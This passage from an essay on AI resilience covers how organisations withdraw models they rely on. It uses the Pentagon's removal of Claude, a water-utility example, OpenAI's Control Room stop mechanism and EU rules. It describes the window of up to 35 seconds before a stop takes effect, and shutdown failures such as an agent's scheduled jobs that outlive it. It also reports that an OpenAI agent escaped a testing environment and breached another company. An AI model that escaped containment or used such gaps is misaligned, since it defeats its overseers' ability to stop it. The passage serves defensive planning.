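where n is the number of exercises a year and c is the cost of each. r is the chance that an exercise causes serious harm, and h is the cost of that harm. p is the chance of a serious withdrawal in a given year, and s is the amount that practice would save if one happened.

Suppose each exercise costs $4,000 in overtime and has a one-in-500 chance of causing $100,000 of damage. Two a year then cost an average of $8,400. If a serious withdrawal would cost an unprepared utility $150,000 and a practised one $60,000, the exercises save money if such a withdrawal happens more than about once in 11 years. Providers retire models every year or so, so that seems a safe assumption for a utility that depends heavily on one. The saving is the hardest number to estimate, but the first exercise will improve the estimate by showing how badly prepared the utility is.

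The risk is also easier to control in an exercise than in an emergency, because the utility picks the day, brings in extra staff and can restore the model in minutes. If the login system fails during a court-ordered shutdown, the utility can't turn the model back on while it fixes the problem.

Some harms shouldn't be weighed against the benefits of an exercise. If staff miss a report of petrol in the water during an exercise, a family could get sick as a result. For that job, the model can keep reading messages with its results hidden from staff. An observer compares its results with the staff's and steps in if staff haven't acted on a dangerous report within, say, ten minutes. This tests staff on real messages at their usual volume and measures how many reports they miss that the model catches.

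The hidden model makes the exercise safer but less realistic, because staff who know about it may pay less attention and a service that depends on it without anyone noticing will keep working. For pump scheduling, where the PLC protects the tanks, the utility should cut the model off completely. For contamination reports, it can keep the hidden model and separately test the phone number, logins and contact list by switching the model off for a few minutes while extra staff watch the incoming messages.

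## Removing a model that an organisation has come to depend on

An organisation that removes a model for good, rather than for a one-day exercise, also has to replace the software, approvals and habits that people built around it, usually while keeping the service running. The US Department of Defense did this in 2026, when it removed Anthropic's Claude.

### The order against Claude

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on classified military networks. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) describes military staff using it to sort satellite images and drone footage and to help identify possible targets.

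The Defense Department wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. After talks broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for firms linked to foreign adversaries. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and a government memo set a 180-day limit.

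| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the decision |
| 3 March | The designation takes effect, with a six-month phase-out |
| Early June | The department is still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements |
| End of August | The 180 days run out |
| 10 September | An official says about 90% of the classified work has moved to other models |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court upholds the designation by two votes to one |
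| By 12 October | The department confirms that it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

The removal took a little over seven months, about six weeks longer than the memo allowed but faster than some people had predicted. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters in March that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, according to Air Force Times. Nobody has published an account of how the department moved faster, so it's unclear whether it streamlined its security reviews or skipped parts of them.

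### Why people kept using it

Staff and contractors told Reuters that they were reluctant to give Claude up. Some thought it was better than the alternatives, and one contractor complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Others had built agents to search large amounts of data and would lose them if they switched models. A Pentagon technologist said some colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create automated workflows, which would have made Claude harder to remove later.

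The dispute also looked as if it might end. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Waiting wasn't unreasonable, since Anthropic was challenging the designation in court. Contractors had to choose between switching quickly to another company's model and removing Claude in a way that let them restore it later.

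A water utility could face the same problem if it appealed against an order to remove its model. Staff who expect to win the appeal have little reason to spend weeks rewriting workflows. The utility could set a date for each job to run without the model, whatever the outcome. If it wins, it will have tested fallbacks in return for some staff time.

### What had to change besides the model

A source close to Palantir, the defence software company that hosted Claude on secure networks, told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. Most of the delay came from the model's integrations, each of which the department had to remove separately. Any replacement also had to pass security reviews before it could be used on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes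 months.

Replacing the model in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which supplies intelligence analysis and helps select targets for weapons, was one of the larger jobs. Reuters' sources said the system used prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software as well as change the model.

The department also ordered contractors to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic's products. It therefore began part of its inventory after the 180 days had started. CISA advises operators to keep such an inventory from the start.

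Users had to relearn their work too, and those who had built the most elaborate workflows had the most to relearn. People who had used Claude for months knew which prompts it handled badly and which answers needed checking. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

### Had Maven already moved?

Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, gave the 90% figure to reporters on 10 September. He said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would be finished by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran. According to 吳's account of the BBC report, Claude was built into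 the military's main intelligence and data system, a description that fits Maven.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile. The department was still testing replacements across its classified systems in early June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Maven could have moved to a replacement that month or in July, which would roughly fit Michael's account. Palantir might have switched the main service then and left Claude in some workflows it hadn't rebuilt. One account may also be wrong. Michael had an interest in presenting the removal as nearly complete, and the anonymous sources may have known only part of a very large system.

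The 90% is also hard to interpret without knowing what the department counted. If it counted workloads, moving nine small ones out of ten would give 90%, even if operations depended most on the tenth.

To check whether a model is still in use, an operator needs a record of the requests that reach it. At the water utility, the gateway can log every request and the program that sent it. A month with no requests is good evidence that the model is no longer used, but a month's log would miss a job that runs once a quarter or a contractor's software that calls the model directly. The utility should also cancel its access keys, ask contractors to cancel theirs, and watch for failures.

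### Other general models took over

The Pentagon replaced Claude with other general models. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, and that the department's main aim was now to have several. He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Michael was defending the department's decision and Sankar was defending a supplier's work, so neither is neutral. Even if both are right, the transition took seven months, and Claude was still available for at least some work during most of that time.

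The case therefore shows the difficulties of replacing one general model with another. It provides almost no evidence on whether the military could do the same work without general reasoning. The closest evidence is one official's remark to Reuters in March that staff were in some cases using Microsoft Excel to search large datasets by hand. The official didn't say how much longer this took or what work staff left undone.

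The way the Pentagon used Claude should have made it easier to withdraw. Kahn described it in March as more like a chatbot than an agent, added on top of existing software and not connected to weapons. If it had gone offline, analysts would have lost summaries and searches, but the underlying software would have kept running. An organisation whose agents place orders or control equipment would find a model harder to remove.

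### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

Compared with seven months, stopping a model is very fast. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in a research job. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job.
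2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its ID to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of recent permission decisions. An agent that issues a command every five seconds could issue seven more before the stop took effect. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay.

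If Control Room itself crashes, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software also refuses all the requests it covers until the service is restored. This is a sensible default for research, where halting a training run mostly wastes time and money. In a service that people rely on, the same default would turn a fault in the control system into an outage. The town's water utility could accept such an outage for pump scheduling, because the PLCs would take over, but not for reading contamination reports unless staff were ready to read them.

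Control Room covers research jobs. Services for customers run on a separate, more centralised architecture, which OpenAI says already has its own ways to take a model offline. Even if those were just as fast, their speed would not show what happens to a customer who depends on the model. If a provider can cut off a dangerous model in 35 seconds, customers may have no more than 35 seconds' warning.

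| | Stopping | Removing |
|---|---|---|
| What ends | The model's output | Every use of the model, and the need for it |
| How long it takes | Up to 35 seconds for OpenAI's research jobs | A little over seven months at the Pentagon |
| Who has to act | A monitoring system or a person on duty | IT staff, contractors, security reviewers and users |
| How to tell that it worked | The software refuses new requests | No requests arrive, and essential functions still meet their minimum service levels |

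OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, lists alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring among its measures. All of these act on the model, so a customer who wants to keep a service running after OpenAI stops a model has to prepare for that separately.

OpenAI has good reason to want a way to stop its agents quickly, because in July 2026 one of them escaped a testing environment and breached another company. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* that OpenAI told two members of Congress in September that it was building automated shutdown.

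### Why withdrawal has to be affordable

The case for fallbacks as a safety measure, rather than just a way to get through outages, has four premises:

1. People must be able to stop a model that they distrust.
2. They will hesitate if stopping it would cause serious harm.
3. The more a service depends on the model, the more harm stopping it causes.
4. Narrow fallbacks reduce that harm.

If all four are true, an operator that builds fallbacks makes it more likely that someone will stop a dangerous model in time.

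An invented example shows how much difference a fallback can make. Suppose staff at the town's water utility suspect that someone has tampered with the model that looks for contamination reports, and an investigation will take three months. About five such reports will arrive in that time. A sound model would miss 2% of them and a tampered one 50%. The table gives the average number missed over the three months.

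| Choice | If the model is sound | If someone has tampered with it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Withdraw it, and nobody reads the messages | 5 | 5 |
| Withdraw it, and staff miss 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Withdraw it, and trained staff miss 4% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Without a fallback, the utility would do better to keep a model that it knew someone had tampered with, because a model that finds half of the reports is better than nobody reading them. With staff who miss 10%, withdrawing the model saves 2 reports if the suspicion is right and costs 0.4 if it's wrong. If p is the chance that someone has tampered with the model, the utility should withdraw it when

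2p > 0.4(1 − p),

or when p is more than about 17%. With better-trained staff, the threshold falls to about 4%. Early suspicions are usually weak, so the quality of the fallback can decide whether the utility should act on one.

The first premise is the easiest to accept. It does assume that people will sometimes notice a problem before the harm is done, because a fallback doesn't help against a fault that nobody suspects.

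The second premise is plausible but has less direct evidence. Pentagon staff stalled, but they liked Claude and didn't think it was dangerous. Their behaviour shows that people resist losing a useful model, even under orders, but not what they would do if they feared it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar hesitation as one way a shutdown could come too late. In its scenario, the person in charge knows the safe action but doesn't take it because of the consequences for the organisation or for themselves.

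The Pentagon case supports the third premise better, because rebuilding and recertifying software took months. But dependence causes serious harm only where the model has no good substitute, and the PLCs are a good substitute for pump scheduling.

The fourth premise is strongest for physical systems with a measurable limit, such as a tank or a drone's battery. It is weakest for open-ended work such as intelligence analysis, where a narrow program might do the searching but not judge what the results mean. People could make that judgement, but more slowly, so for this kind of work the argument mostly supports keeping enough trained people.

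### What could go wrong with relying on fallbacks

A fallback might encourage an operator to use a model it would otherwise reject. Suppose that, without a fallback, a bank would accept a 1% chance per year of a fault that costs $1 million, which is an expected loss of $10,000 a year. A fallback reduces the cost of a fault to $400,000. If the bank then accepts a cheaper model with a 4% chance of a fault per year, its expected loss rises to $16,000 a year.

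The bank can guard against this by assuming there is no fallback when it decides whether a model is safe enough to use. Another reason to assume this is that a fallback can't undo what the model did before anyone suspected it. If the model has been approving fraudulent payments for a month, switching to manual approval stops the next payment but doesn't recover the earlier ones.

People can also be harmed because the fallback is worse than the model. In the contamination example, withdrawing a sound model leads to more missed reports, and in a hospital or a war a needless withdrawal could do much more harm. The majority of judges, who upheld the Pentagon's designation, raised this concern, citing the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s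 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

An organisation's dependence on a model is a good reason not to withdraw it over every small doubt. It is also a reason to prepare for losing the model, since an operation that fails when its model is shut down would also fail in an ordinary outage. Choosing a supplier with fewer restrictions removes just one of the ways to lose a model.

Michael's answer to dependence is to use several suppliers, which is probably right for a dispute with one company. If the Pentagon had approved and tested a second model by March, it would have done much of the recertification before the order, and its staff would have known the second model's weaknesses. It would still have had to rebuild workflows that worked only with Claude.

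A second supplier gives less protection when the two models share a data centre or make the same mistakes, and it gives no protection against a decision to stop using general models for a task. The second supplier may also impose conditions similar to the first's. Scientific American reported that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash. Several suppliers may be enough for a service that can tolerate a few days' disruption, but an essential function that has to resume within hours still needs a fallback that doesn't use a general model.

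The hardest problem may be competition. Suppose the bank with five people in customer service keeps another five trained in case the model is withdrawn, for $300,000 a year. A rival that skips this can charge customers less, and in most years nothing will happen to justify the spending. AI developers face similar pressure over their own safeguards. OpenAI put the compute overhead of its new safety monitoring at 20%, days after Anthropic argued that its own safeguards were good enough to make slowing down unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

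The bank can reduce the cost by giving the extra five people other work and having them practise one day a month, but that won't remove the pressure entirely. A rule that applies to every bank would do more, because then no bank could save money by being unprepared.

### Dependencies that block a shutdown

Carlucci and colleagues propose a requirement that would reveal dependence before an emergency. They used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis to study a generic AI company that uses its own coding agent. The method starts from losses that an organisation won't accept, identifies the hazardous conditions that could lead to them, and turns each condition into rules for the system.

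One of their eight hazards is a deployment that "creates dependencies that prevent safe rollback or shutdown". Three rules follow from it:

- The company must not create such dependencies at any point during operation.
- If one appears anyway, the system must detect it and restore the ability to shut down before the AI continues any safety-relevant action.
- If losses have already occurred, the company must stop the AI by other means, such as cutting its network connection or credentials, and redesign the deployment before using it again.

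If a town depends on the model so much that staff can't safely shut it down, the second rule could cause the same harm as a shutdown, because it forbids the model to act until staff fix the problem. The rule works best if staff detect the dependency while the fallback is weakening but still available. The water utility, for example, could set a warning for when only one dispatcher who can write repair orders by hand is left. It could then give the model no new jobs until it has trained a replacement for the dispatcher who resigned. If the last dispatcher leaves before then, the utility should borrow one from a neighbouring utility and pause the model's repair orders only once that person has started.

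Other obstacles are technical. Carlucci and colleagues list general ways a shutdown can fail or do damage, and several would apply to the utility's agent.

| What can go wrong | An invented example at the water utility |
|---|---|
| The stop depends on the model's cooperation | The "off switch" is a message asking the agent to finish its tasks |
| Programs that the model started keep running | A nightly job that the agent set up continues to send repair orders |
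| The stop interrupts a change halfway | The agent has deleted the old valve map but not yet saved the new one |
| The stopped model still holds a shared resource | The agent has locked the crew rota, so the dispatcher can't edit it |
| An old permission outlives its cancellation | The rota accepts the agent's password for another hour |

The utility can check for most of these by stopping the agent at random moments on a copy of the system. The nightly job should appear in the utility's list of the agent's scheduled tasks.

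Someone also needs the authority to order that a model be stopped. Carlucci and colleagues found that companies' published safety documents describe a capability to pause a model or fall back to a weaker trusted model or a human-led process, but don't name anyone to carry it out. The documents do name an executive-level safety team that can authorise early internal use of a model before a full audit is complete. Because the analysis used only public documents, the companies may well have assigned the power to pause a model internally, and Carlucci and colleagues haven't confirmed that any of the hazards they identified occur in practice. A utility could easily make the same omission if it puts a manager in charge of adding AI without making anyone responsible for removing it.

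### European rules on stopping, backup and exit

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, override their output, and interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt in a safe state. Article 15 requires these systems to have suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so the article permits a fallback but does not require one.

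A utility could therefore comply with Article 14 by using a model that stops cleanly, even if nobody could then do the model's work. But Article 26 requires an organisation using a high-risk system to suspend it if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. An operator without a fallback might then have to choose between breaking the law and interrupting an essential function.

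Many uses of general models fall outside these articles. In water supply, the high-risk category covers safety components, such as a system that monitors water pressure to protect the network. A model that schedules pumps to save electricity probably isn't a safety component, though one that monitors for contamination might be. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover a European equivalent of the Pentagon case.

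Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, Articles 14 and 15 were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure and August 2028 for products. Operators should check the current consolidated text before planning around these dates.

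Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the Act has let the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, as Constantin points out. An operator could lose its model this way even if its own use was not high-risk.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) comes closer to requiring preparation for a withdrawal. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Article 28 requires these firms to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. They must be able to leave the provider without disrupting their business, breaking other rules, or harming the continuity and quality of their service to customers. They must also document their exit plans, test them sufficiently, review them periodically, and identify an alternative provider or a way to bring the work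 in-house.

A general model that a bank rents to screen payments for fraud would normally fall under DORA's rules. If the Pentagon had been subject to them, it would have needed an inventory, an alternative and a tested plan before March. But DORA doesn't require the alternative to be narrow, so a bank can name a second general model.

DORA also requires contracts for critical or important functions to include a transition period in which the provider keeps supplying the service while the firm replaces it. This helps when a contract ends or a provider retires a model, but not when the bank suspects that the model is approving fraudulent payments, and it may not help if the Commission orders a withdrawal. The bank would have to test its exit plan with no transition period to find out whether the plan covers those cases.
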